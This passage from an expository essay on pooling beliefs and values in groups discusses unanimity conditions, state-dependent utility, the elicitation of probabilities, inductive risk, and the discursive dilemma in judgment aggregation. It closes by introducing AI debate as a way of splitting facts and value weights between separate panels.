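where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures caution. At α = 1, the wall scores −5 and the Commission doesn't build it. At α = 0, it scores +5 and the Commission does. With any fixed α, the scores never reverse a ranking that holds under every probability in the set, so the Commission still respects the agreements that the theorem protects.

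Without a rule like this, a group can lose out over a series of choices. The Commission could swap a sure gain of 1 for the wall, then swap the wall for a sure 0. Neither swap goes against its ranking, but it ends up 1 worse off. Scoring every option prevents this. However, the group then has a complete ranking again, and with a fixed α that ranking respects unanimity but generally doesn't follow expected utility.

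### Slight differences in what is most plausible

Bewley's rule treats every probability in the set alike, but people usually find some more plausible than others. Nakamura uses a model in which each person has an allowance c(p) for each probability p, which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The person considers A at least as good as B if, under every p, A's expected utility plus c(p) is at least B's. A can therefore count as at least as good as B even if its expected utility is slightly lower under a less plausible probability.

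Nakamura proves that this flexibility makes the condition stricter. If the group also fits this model and respects unanimity, its most plausible probabilities must be among the most plausible for every member with positive weight. It isn't enough for every member to consider them possible.

Suppose France finds 50 percent most plausible, Britain finds 51 percent most plausible, and neither rules anything out. Let Britain's allowance be 100 × (p − 0.51)². A contract that affects only Britain costs 1.01 and pays 2 if the warming happens, so it is worth 2p − 1.01. At 50 percent it loses 0.01, which Britain's allowance exactly covers, and at every other probability the allowance more than covers any loss. Britain therefore wants the contract, and France is indifferent. But if the Commission finds 50 percent most plausible, its allowance there is zero, so it can't approve a contract that loses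 0.01. A similar contract causes a conflict with Britain if the Commission finds any value other than 51 percent most plausible, and with France if that value is anything other than 50 percent, so one of the two countries must have no weight.

The loss in this example is tiny compared with the stakes. Like the theorem about Dick and Jane, Nakamura's result shows that a conflict exists but doesn't show that it is large. His model also lets preferences be intransitive, which is harder to accept in a group than in a person. But requiring the group's preferences to be transitive doesn't remove the problem, because the group must then follow Bewley's rule with a set of probabilities drawn from those that every member with weight finds most plausible.

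The restriction to people with the same tastes doesn't carry over easily either. The allowances are measured in units of utility, so changing the scale of someone's utilities changes their allowances. A condition about agreed tastes therefore can't isolate beliefs the way it does under Bewley's rule, and Nakamura leaves open whether another reasonable condition would work.

### When undecided people seem to agree

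Under Bewley's rule, the unanimity condition applies only to members who have made up their minds. Kurata and Nakamura point out that undecided members may also have reasons that the group should consider. They study a *dual* condition, under which the group must not consider A at least as good as B if no member does. This is the ex ante Pareto condition when everyone has a single probability, but it requires more when people are undecided.

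In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. Both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform in state A | 30 | −70 | −20 |
| Reform in state B | −70 | 30 | −20 |
| Expected utility if state A has probability 0.8 | +10 | −50 | −20 |
| Expected utility if state A has probability 0.2 | −50 | +10 | −20 |

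Ann and Bob each favor the reform under some probability, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform under every probability. Under the dual condition, the group therefore can't consider the status quo at least as good either. Yet a group that weights their utilities equally gets a utility of −20 from the reform in both states, so it must prefer the status quo whatever probabilities it uses.

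The reform is the bookmaker's bet with the stakes multiplied by 100, but the two people in that bet had different beliefs, while Ann and Bob have the same set of probabilities. Ann relies on a probability of 0.8 to support the reform, and Bob relies on 0.2. Agreement can therefore be spurious even when people share all their beliefs, because each can rely on a different probability from the same set.

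Unequal weights could avoid the conflict here, but a change in the stakes would bring it back, as with the bookmaker's bet. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when each member cares about something the others are indifferent to, the dual condition holds only if either everyone with positive weight has the same single probability or one person's utilities determine the group's.

This seems a better reason for rejecting the dual condition than for giving one politician all the weight. Ann and Bob have each said only that they can't rule out a personal gain. The group can rule out that both will gain, since one of them loses 70 in either state.

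The dual condition does not force a dictatorship when people are undecided only about values. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, assume that the odds are known, that each person has a set of utility functions, and that some pair of outcomes has the same ranking under all of these functions. The condition then requires only that, whenever one utility function is picked from each member's set, the group's set includes a weighted sum of those picked, up to a change of scale.

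When probabilities are uncertain, Kurata and Nakamura limit the dual condition to people with the same tastes. For every choice of one plausible probability from each member, the group's set must then include some weighted average of those probabilities. This sets a minimum size for the group's set, whereas Danan and colleagues' condition sets a maximum.

Sometimes a single probability is enough for the group. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of A is above 0.7. Ann now thinks this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. The maximum alone would let the group adopt 0.8 and approve the reform, but the minimum rules this out. Any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6 satisfies both the maximum and the minimum.

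The European Commission can't use a single probability in this way. France and Britain both find every probability from 40 to 50 percent plausible, so the minimum requires the Commission to include them all. If both governments value the sea wall for the same reason and it costs 45, both are undecided about building it, and the Commission has to be undecided too.

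## Whether beliefs and values can be elicited separately at all

Separate pooling requires a list of probabilities and a list of utilities from each member. Many economists prefer to infer both from people's choices, which they trust more than people's statements. But expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so an observer can infer only the product from a choice and has to assume something about one of the factors to separate them.

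The usual assumption is *state independence*, meaning that an outcome has the same utility whichever state occurs. This is often false, in which case utility is *state-dependent*. For example, a hundred dollars may be worth less to someone who is too ill to enjoy it, or more to someone with medical bills to pay.

### The same choices with different beliefs

Suppose Rosa doesn't know whether she will be ill next year. She is indifferent between a promise of $300 if she is ill and a promise of $100 if she is healthy, and she would accept the same three-to-one rate for any other amounts. At least three explanations fit these preferences.

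| Probability of illness | Worth of a dollar when healthy | Worth of a dollar when ill | Worth of $300 if ill | Worth of $100 if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/3 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 90 | 90 |

Watching Rosa make more bets on her health would not reveal her probability of illness, because in every row a dollar paid if she is ill counts a third as much as a dollar paid if she is healthy. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits her choices if the value of money to her when she is ill changes to compensate.

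The standard axioms don't settle the matter either. They require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and Rosa does, since she prefers more money whether she is ill or healthy. The theory then uses the first row because it is the only one in which a dollar is worth the same in both states. Mongin credits Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane with stressing that this choice partly begs the question, because infinitely many state-dependent utilities represent the same preferences.

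The duel shows how much can depend on the way preferences are divided into beliefs and values. Whether a person lives or dies is the standard example of state dependence, and offering the men side bets would reveal little about their beliefs, since a man killed in the duel couldn't spend his winnings. Each man's willingness to fight is consistent with the original figures, but also with a belief that his chances are even.

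| Each man's chance of winning, by his own belief | His utility if he wins | His utility if he loses | His expected utility of the duel | Averaged utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | −5 | +0.10 | −2 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | −1.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the second row the men agree about the facts, so their agreement to fight is not spurious, and a group that pools probabilities and utilities separately lets them fight. In the first row, such a group stops them. An observer who knows only what the men would choose can't tell whether the group would let them fight.

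The person-by-person rule doesn't have this problem because it uses only the products. The duel is worth +0.10 to each man in either row, so the group doesn't have to find out what either of them believes.

### What state dependence does to the theorems

Mongin (1998), in *The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory*, asked whether the impossibility depends on state independence. The impossibility disappears if utilities can vary with the state without limit. The group can then use the person-by-person rule, because the result has the same form as each member's own valuation, a sum of one term for each state.

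In the example of the farmer and the shopkeeper, the farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.6 and the shopkeeper gives it 0.2. The group values the farmer's tractor at 6 if it comes only in a flood and at 4 if it comes only when there is no flood. It values the shopkeeper's awning at 2 and 8 under the same conditions. No single probability of a flood fits all four figures if each item is worth the same whether or not there is a flood. If an item's value can depend on whether there is a flood, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits.

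| Group's probability of a flood | Value of the tractor in a flood, and otherwise | Value of the awning in a flood, and otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 and 8 | 4 and 16 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 and 20 | 2.5 and 40 |

A probability of 0.8 fits the group's choices as well as 0.2 does, even though it is higher than either person's, so the group's probability is useless as a forecast. The changing values are artificial too. Neither the farmer nor the shopkeeper thinks a flood changes what a tractor or an awning is worth. The values change only because the two disagree about how likely the flood is.

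Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had described the same problem for two people in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991). Dropping state independence produces a continuum of compromises, but also an "extreme underdetermination" of probability and utility. Mongin also thought that dropping it gave up too much. He wrote that without further restrictions "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." Bayesianism, in his sense, requires people to have definite probabilities as well as utilities.

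An observer needs information beyond ordinary choices to restore meaning to the probabilities. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 asking people how they would choose if the probabilities were different. Rosa might imagine that she has an even chance of being ill, and say what payment when ill would then be worth as much to her as $100 when healthy.

- If she answers $100, money is worth the same to her in both states, so her actual choices imply a probability of illness of 0.25.
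- If she answers $300, money is worth a third as much when she is ill, and the probability is 0.5.
- If she answers about $33, money is worth three times as much when she is ill, and the probability is 0.1.

Mongin applied this method to the group and all its members, and required the group to respect unanimity in both the real and the imagined choices. These requirements again produce dictators, though only for particular events. He illustrated the conditions with two people on vacation. In good weather, the adventurous one cares whether they go climbing or canoeing but not whether they picnic or swim, and the quiet one cares about the second choice but not the first. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do.

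Suppose good weather can be either excellent or fair. If everyone imagines the same probabilities, the group's odds of excellent against fair weather must match one vacationer's, because in both states each vacationer cares about something the other is indifferent to. The argument doesn't apply to bad weather, where their tastes coincide. Mongin also proved a counterpart for values. If no one's tastes change between excellent and fair weather, and the vacationers disagree about the odds of one against the other, the group's tastes in good weather must match one vacationer's.

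A group could therefore have a belief dictator for some events, a value dictator for others, and neither for the rest. Mongin thought it would be an exaggeration to say that the paradox had gone, but he accepted that it had not returned in its original form. Schervish and his co-authors found that a compromise between two people is possible only under very restrictive conditions once the observer can identify how utilities depend on the state.

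The method has its own weakness, since Rosa may not know how she would choose if she held different beliefs. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, instead used choices among plans that specify how a person will act and bet after receiving each possible piece of information. Karni obtained a unique prior by assuming enough structure on those choices and updating by Bayes' rule. Mongin (2011) also rejected the view, which he attributed to the philosopher Donald Davidson, that decision theory can't separate desire from belief empirically. These replies show that the separation is possible in principle, but a committee would need much more than a record of its members' ordinary decisions.

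### Bets by people who already have a stake

A person's bets on an event can misrepresent their beliefs if the person already stands to gain or lose from it, even when money is worth the same to them in every state. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld in 1999) analyzes this problem and compares three ways of obtaining an expert's probability.

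- With lotteries, the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance. The questioner varies the known chance until the expert is indifferent.
- With a scoring rule, the expert states a probability and earns more the closer it is to what happens.
- With promissory notes, the expert names a fair price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

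All three methods reveal the expert's true probability if the expert's utility is proportional to money. If it isn't, lotteries still work as long as the expert has no other stake in the event. The expert either wins the prize or doesn't, so the value of intermediate sums doesn't matter. The other two methods can go wrong even without a stake. Under a typical scoring rule, for example, a cautious expert may move the answer toward 50 percent, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. This distortion shrinks toward zero as the payments do.

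None of the methods is reliable when an expert has both a stake and a utility that isn't proportional to money. The error can be large, as it is for Cai and Djal, who insured each other against changes in the oil price. Cai gives a high price a probability of two in three and will have $2 if the price is high and 10 cents if it isn't. Djal is in the reverse position. Because their utility is the logarithm of their money, an extra cent is worth 20 times as much to either of them when they have 10 cents as when they have $2.

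Suppose someone offers Cai a note with a very small face value that pays only if the price is high. To Cai, a cent counts for 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, when the price is high and 1/3 × 1/0.10, or 10/3, when it is not. Cai pays for the note in both states but collects in only one, so it is worth (1/3)/(1/3 + 10/3) of its face value to Cai, or about 9 cents on the dollar.

| | Probability of a high price | Price per dollar of a small note before the swap | Price per dollar after the swap |
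|---|---|---|---|
| Cai | 0.67 | 9 cents | 69 cents |
| Djal | 0.33 | 91 cents | 31 cents |

Anyone who treated the prices before the swap as beliefs would conclude that Cai considers a high price very unlikely and Djal considers it very likely, which is the wrong way round. Small lotteries would give the same misleading figures, however small the payments, because the distortion comes from what Cai and Djal already own. Swapping a dollar for a dollar nearly removes the distortion by making their holdings almost equal in the two states.

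If they kept trading notes, however, they would stop only when Cai had $1.40 with a high price and 70 cents with a low one, and Djal had the reverse. Each would then value a small note at exactly 50 cents on the dollar, although their beliefs would still differ. Kadane and Winkler found especially extreme results like this for a market at equilibrium. People trade until one more note is worth its market price to them, so the price they name reflects the market price rather than their own probability.

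Bacharach's consultants have no such stakes, but residents of a valley have a great deal at stake in a flood. Experts may also care about the decision that their forecast will influence. A hydrologist who wants a dam has a reason to overstate the risk of flooding. Boutilier (2012) studied payments for such experts. The model assumes that the expert knows which forecasts lead to which decisions and that the organization knows the expert's utility for each decision, which it needs in order to trust the expert's probabilities.

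Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compared betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable within a range and has to be replaced with another instrument outside it. He wrote that the stakes should be small compared with the bettor's fortune, but not so small as to bore him. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, similarly report that the theoretical literature stresses that recovering people's probabilities from their reports requires strong assumptions or adjustments to the reports.

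### What direct questions assume

Another method is to ask people directly. If Rosa says she has a one in ten chance of being ill, her answer identifies one row of her table, which no number of bets on her health could do. Direct questions are also the basis of the two-panel design, in which one panel of judges in an AI debate supplies facts and another supplies value weights.

Such questions assume that people have definite numbers in mind, can report them and are willing to do so honestly. According to Mongin, the economist Jacques Drèze considered verbal reports unreliable in principle. But Rosa's choices alone don't narrow down her probability at all, so even an imperfect report adds information. A questioner can also check an expert's stated probabilities against outcomes over many forecasts, but has no comparable test for a stated value weight.

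Asking for one weight per outcome also reintroduces the assumption of state independence. Rosa can't give a single weight for $100 if it matters three times as much to her when she is ill as when she is well. The questioner has to know in advance that her health changes how much money matters to her, and ask about money in illness and in health separately.

Weights can contain factual beliefs too. Mongin points out that a hole in the ozone layer seems bad because of certain scientific facts, and that a fortune is worth less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow. Suppose a respondent thinks a hole has a 50 percent chance of causing 1,000 cancers, and so rates it as bad as 500 cancers. The group's experts put the chance at 10 percent, which would make it as bad as 100. If the group uses the weight of 500, it is relying on the respondent's forecast instead of its experts'. If it multiplies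 500 by 10 percent, it gets 50 instead of 100, because it has discounted for the uncertainty twice.

The group can avoid this mistake by asking how bad a cancer is and having experts estimate the number of cancers. But how bad a cancer is depends on how well doctors can treat it, so the group may have to divide the question again. Direct questions work best when the questioner already knows which facts affect the respondent's values.

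### Whether a factual verdict contains a value judgment

Philosophers have raised the opposite worry, that values affect answers to factual questions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

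Two toxicologists might each give a chemical a 95 percent chance of being safe. One declares it safe, and the other, who worries more about poisoning people, does not. If a group records only their verdicts, it will mistake a difference in values for a disagreement about the facts.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a veterinarian might give to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 99.9 percent chance of being free of live virus. If live virus would harm a child 10,000 times as much as good vaccine would help, the doctor needs a probability above 99.99 percent. If the ratio for a monkey is only 100 to 1, the veterinarian needs about 99 percent. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for everyone will mislead one of them, but both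 can use the 99.9 percent figure.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that the probability is 99.9 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99.9 percent, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they need to accept other hypotheses. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious against his view, and admitted that he needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also conceded that science as he described it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

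Separate pooling needs only reports of personal confidence, and Rudner's objection is weaker against these than against claims about how well the evidence supports a hypothesis. An expert can be 80 percent confident of rain without accepting any theory about that confidence.

But experts make many smaller decisions before they arrive at a number. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*, describe the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of testing whether dioxin causes cancer. A strict standard for statistical significance makes toxicologists more likely to miss a real effect, which endangers public health, and a lax one makes false alarms more likely, which costs industry money. The standard can also affect whether they conclude that small doses are harmless or that the risk rises steadily from zero.

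Jeffrey's approach can handle part of this. If one model predicts no extra cancers at a low dose and the other predicts ten per million people, an expert who finds them equally plausible can report an expected five per million without choosing between them. But the expert still has to decide which models to consider and how much data to collect.

Researchers still disagree about whether such decisions must involve social values. Dressel notes that many specialists now reject value-free science, either as impossible or as a poor ideal, and examines whether inductive risk refutes it in principle. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that it doesn't. They say significance tests help establish whether data show a real effect, and accepting a theory takes several further kinds of evidence. They also think social values would encourage wishful thinking and make scientific disagreements harder to resolve.

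The decision about how much data to collect seems to threaten separate pooling less than the choice of a verdict does. An expert may reasonably run a smaller study when a mistake would do little harm, and will then report a less informed probability. But if the expert updates correctly on the results, caring about how harmful a mistake would be gives no reason to report a higher or lower probability.

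## What goes wrong when each disputed point is decided separately

People who share the same values, like the business partners who care only about profit, can average their probabilities without rejecting what they all want, provided they average the probabilities of the outcomes that matter to the decision. Groups often divide a decision into separate points instead, settle each one, and derive the decision from the results. They can then reject what every member wants, even if they all share the same values.

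### A verdict that no judge supports

In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. They agree that the law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused the harm.

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
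| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In *conclusion-based* voting, the judges vote only on damages, and here they unanimously refuse them. In *premise-based* voting, they vote on each of the three questions and apply the law to the results. Each question gets two yes votes, so the panel awards damages that every judge would refuse.

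The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had already described a milder version, which Dietrich and Mongin retell in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (2010). Three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and compensation is due only if both are true. One judge says yes to both questions, another only to the first, and the third only to the second. Premise-based voting, which settles each question by majority, awards compensation although only one of the judges thinks it is due. Kornhauser and Sager suggested that the court vote on which method to use.

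List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. A group that votes by majority on everything may accept premises that contradict its conclusion, and to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority. They prove that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can handle every combination of members' judgments, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent verdicts. Premise-based voting gives up the equal treatment of propositions. Bonnefon found in two experiments that phrasing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse people's preferences between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

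Overruling a majority is easier to defend than overruling everyone. A group that takes its reasons seriously should expect those reasons to change some decisions, but in the damages case the panel adopted a conclusion that none of its members had reached.

### How far a different voting rule helps

The panel could require more than two-thirds of the votes to accept each premise. Fewer than a third of the judges would then have rejected each accepted premise. If the panel accepts all three, at least one judge must have accepted all three, so the panel can't award damages that every judge opposes. With ten premises that must all hold, the panel would have to require more than 90 percent of the votes on each to guarantee this.

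This works because every premise is required. Suppose instead that a three-member panel funds a project if the project meets at least two of four criteria. If the panel votes on each criterion and gives each member's vote equal weight, it must decide how many votes each criterion needs.

- If three of the criteria need at least two votes each, let every member accept the fourth criterion and a different one of those three. Everyone wants to fund the project, but the panel accepts only the fourth criterion and refuses.
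- To avoid this, at least two criteria must need only one vote. Let one member accept only the first of these, another accept only the second, and the third accept nothing. Everyone wants to refuse, but the panel accepts two criteria and funds the project.

Nehring proves a general theorem about rules that decide each premise only from the members' verdicts on it. He assumes that these rules respect unanimity on each premise and that extra support never turns a yes into a no. He also assumes that accepting another premise never makes a favorable decision unfavorable. If no single premise is necessary or sufficient for a favorable decision, any such rule either lets one person decide every premise or violates the Pareto condition at some profile. The only exceptions are a few decision rules with at most four premises, such as "two out of three" or "A and B, or C and D". For these, majority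 voting by an odd number of people avoids both problems.

When some premises are necessary or sufficient for the conclusion, the group can set them aside one at a time. If none remain, as when every premise is necessary, the group can avoid the conflict by choosing suitable thresholds. Otherwise, it can avoid the conflict only if at least one member has the power to settle some premise alone, in at least one direction.

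Dividing the premises among experts can produce a group decision that every member opposes, even in the simplest cases. Suppose a decision requires both A and B, one member decides A, and the other decides B. If the first accepts only A and the second accepts only B, both reject the decision, but the group approves it. Nehring proves that a conflict of this kind is possible whenever two premises have no expert in common. If the group uses weighted majority voting, avoiding every conflict requires the same winning coalitions on each premise, so the group can't give people more weight on the premises they know best.

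A group can avoid overruling its members by deciding the premises together. One rule chooses the consistent set of verdicts whose least popular verdict has the most support. But a change of mind about one premise can then alter the group's verdict on another. Suppose damages require only duty and negligence. Among seven judges, two accept both, two accept only negligence, one accepts only duty, and two accept neither. The group finds negligence but no duty. If the two who accepted neither come to accept duty, the group finds a duty but no negligence, although nobody has changed their mind about negligence.

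### Whose decision it is

Nehring thinks the argument for following a unanimous preference is strong in cases of *shared self-interest*, where the decision affects the members' own interests, and weak in cases of *shared responsibility*, where they decide on behalf of someone else. He assumes that the members know one another's judgments and have finished discussing them, so the group has no private information left to collect.

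In a case from List and Pettit, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. As with the three judges, each of three employees rejects a different condition, so every condition wins a majority. Premise-based voting therefore commits them to giving up the pay rise, though none of them wants to.

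Nehring offers two defenses of unanimity in such cases. First, disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly, so the group has no reason to correct its members. Second, even if some members are mistaken, people have a right to make mistakes about their own interests. He adds that public reasons can help justify a decision to people who oppose it, but there is little point in justifying a decision to everyone when nobody supports it. This seems right to me, since the employees could reverse the decision the next day and no one would object.

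The judges' decision is a case of shared responsibility. The damages would go to the plaintiff, so the judges have no interests of their own that the panel needs to respect. Nehring also argues that their opinions about damages add no evidence beyond their answers on the premises. Suppose one judge had rejected all three premises and the other two had accepted all three. Each premise would still have passed by two votes to one, but two judges would now favor damages. If duty, negligence and causation depend on separate evidence, it shouldn't matter whether the three "no" votes come from one judge or from three.

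That is a good argument against treating the judges' unanimity as decisive, but it doesn't show that the panel should award damages. If a vote of two to one justifies about two-thirds confidence in a premise, and the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 8 in 27, or about 30 percent, so a panel that only wanted to be right about damages would refuse to award them. A court may still have reasons to apply its standard of proof to each premise separately.

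### Pooling each point, then multiplying

Replacing votes with probabilities preserves the members' degrees of confidence, but the conflict can remain. In another of Nehring's examples, two investors share profits equally and care only about the expected return. A project pays back ten times its cost if A and B both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the probability that both happen is above 0.1. Each investor considers A and B independent.

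| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Investor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Group, pooling each point and multiplying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each investor expects to get back 90 cents for every dollar invested and wants to refuse. Linear and geometric pooling both give the group a probability of 0.5 for each point, so the group expects $2.50 per dollar and invests. The group would reverse the investors' shared preference whenever the probability of success needed to justify investing is between 0.09 and 0.25.

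The formula for Dick and Jane applies here too, with a second probability in place of the utility. It gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the gap between 0.25 and 0.09.

Some other formulas avoid the conflict here. If the group multiplies the investors' probabilities for each event and takes the square root, without rescaling, it gets 0.3 for A and 0.3 for B, and so 0.09 for both. But if the project needs only one of the two events, each investor gives it a 91 percent chance, while the group gives it 51 percent.

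Nehring proves that for some decisions, every formula that pools each point separately and treats members alike will fail. A machine might have three backup circuits, each with a battery and a switch that must both work, and run if at least one circuit works. Three inspectors assess the six parts and consider them independent.

- In one case, each inspector gives 0.9 to both parts of a different circuit and 0.1 to everything else. Each thinks the machine has an 81 percent chance of running.
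- In the other, each inspector gives 0.9 to two parts in different circuits and 0.1 to everything else, with no part getting 0.9 from more than one inspector. Each now thinks the chance is 18 percent.

In both cases, every part gets one report of 0.9 and two of 0.1, so the group must make the same decision in both. If the group uses the machine only when it is more than 50 percent likely to run, it overrules all three inspectors in one of the cases.

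### Pooling the joint probabilities

The investors can avoid the conflict by averaging their probabilities for each combination of A and B.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Investor 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Linear pool | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Geometric pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The linear pool still gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, but it keeps the probability of both at 0.09, so the group refuses the project, as both investors want. The geometric pool doesn't help, since it again puts the probability of both at 0.25.

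But the linear pool no longer treats A and B as independent. If the group learned that A had happened, it would lower its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.18, even though neither investor thinks A has anything to do with B. One rationale is that A is evidence that the first investor is the better forecaster, and the first investor doubts B.

Which method is better depends on how the investors' reliability on A relates to their reliability on B. Suppose one investor has the right probabilities for both events, but the group doesn't know which one. The chance of both events is then 0.09 either way, as in the linear pool. Suppose instead that each investor is equally likely to be right about each event, and that who is right about A is independent of who is right about B. The chance of both events could then be 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.01, which averages 0.25. Pooling each point separately therefore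 makes sense when people's expertise on one point is unrelated to their expertise on another.

This also bears on a puzzle Nehring raises about responsibility. If the investors were trustees managing money for a child, he would let the group rely on 0.25 and invest. Yet either trustee acting alone would rightly refuse, and acting together gives them no new information. Nehring answers that a group can have beliefs that differ from its members'. I think the trustees would also need a reason to believe that their strengths on the two points are unrelated. Otherwise they would be risking the child's money because of how they divided up the question.

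Pooling joint probabilities takes more work than pooling each point separately. Every judge has to assess every point, so the group can't assign A to one specialist and B to another. The group also has to keep each judge's answers together, because separate lists of probabilities for A and for B don't show which answers came from the same judge. If the judges consider the points independent, a computer can multiply each judge's separate probabilities to get the joint ones. If they don't, each judge has to supply probabilities for the combinations. Ten yes/no points have 1,024 combinations, so each judge has to supply 1,023 probabilities instead of ten.

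A group could ask its members only for the probability of the final event, but it would then have no record of which points they disagreed about. Nehring makes a similar objection to the linear pool. The pool's probability for "A and B" doesn't follow from its probabilities for A and for B, so he thinks the group's decision is less clearly based on reasons.

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) suggest an intermediate method that first pools the probabilities of the basic events and then uses an estimate of how those events are correlated. The estimate could come from pooling the correlations in the members' beliefs. That wouldn't help the investors, because each thinks the correlation is zero, so the group would still arrive at 0.25.

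### Whether unanimity is to blame

Philosophers and economists have proved many impossibility theorems about combining yes/no verdicts on logically connected propositions, which Mongin calls *logical aggregation*. An earlier theorem assumed *independence*, meaning that the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition. If the propositions are connected in enough ways, the group must then either copy one member or give the same verdicts regardless of the members' verdicts.

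Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, considers this condition too strong. Before a society decides whether "the budget should be balanced or marijuana should be legalized", it should find out what people think of each part. He therefore requires independence only for simple propositions, which the group's language doesn't break into parts. He also requires the group to accept any proposition, simple or compound, that all its members accept. When enough compound propositions connect the simple ones, the group must still copy one member.

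If the unanimity condition also applies only to simple propositions, the group can decide those by majority vote and deduce the rest. Mongin therefore blames the impossibility on unanimity about compound propositions. People may all accept "p or q or r" because each accepts a different one of the three. Mongin compares this with spurious unanimity about uncertain options. He expects many economists to resist his diagnosis because the unanimity condition is close to the Pareto principle.

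One objection is that a compound proposition can be better supported than its parts. Suppose three investigators know that one of three people in a locked building started a fire, but each suspects a different person. A majority vote on each suspect clears all three, so the group concludes that none of them did it. Their reasons for suspecting a particular person conflict, but they all have the same good reason to believe that one of the three is guilty. List and Pettit note that premises have "no independent mark of priority", and that some people may find a compound proposition easier to settle than its parts. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, point out that a group can frame the same problem in different but equivalent languages, and argue that the result shouldn't depend on which language it uses.

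Mongin considered the related objection that a richer language might break his simple propositions into parts. He replied that any language has its own basic propositions, and independence can apply to those. But the group's best evidence may not be about the basic propositions, and in the fire case it isn't.

Choosing the premises differently doesn't make full unanimity workable either. Dietrich and Mongin later let a group treat any propositions as premises and required independence only for those. They proved that if the premises are connected in certain ways, a group of three or more that respects unanimity on every proposition and reaches a verdict on each must still copy one member's verdicts on the premises.

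The investigators would do better to report probabilities. If each gives their own suspect 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the linear pool assigns every suspect a probability of one-third, and the group remains certain that one of them is guilty. Dietrich and List find more generally that, under conditions like those that force a group giving yes/no judgments to copy one member, a group that reports probabilities can average its members' probabilities for the premises.

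## AI debates that take facts from one panel and value weights from another

A group can also give the factual questions to one set of people and the questions of value to another. *AI debate*, a procedure from AI safety research, could be adapted to do this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest debaters will tend to win.

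Many tasks that researchers want to supervise in this way aren't purely factual. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Even an expert would find the result hard to evaluate, and evaluating it requires some human judgment. Advice on public policy mixes facts and values even more.

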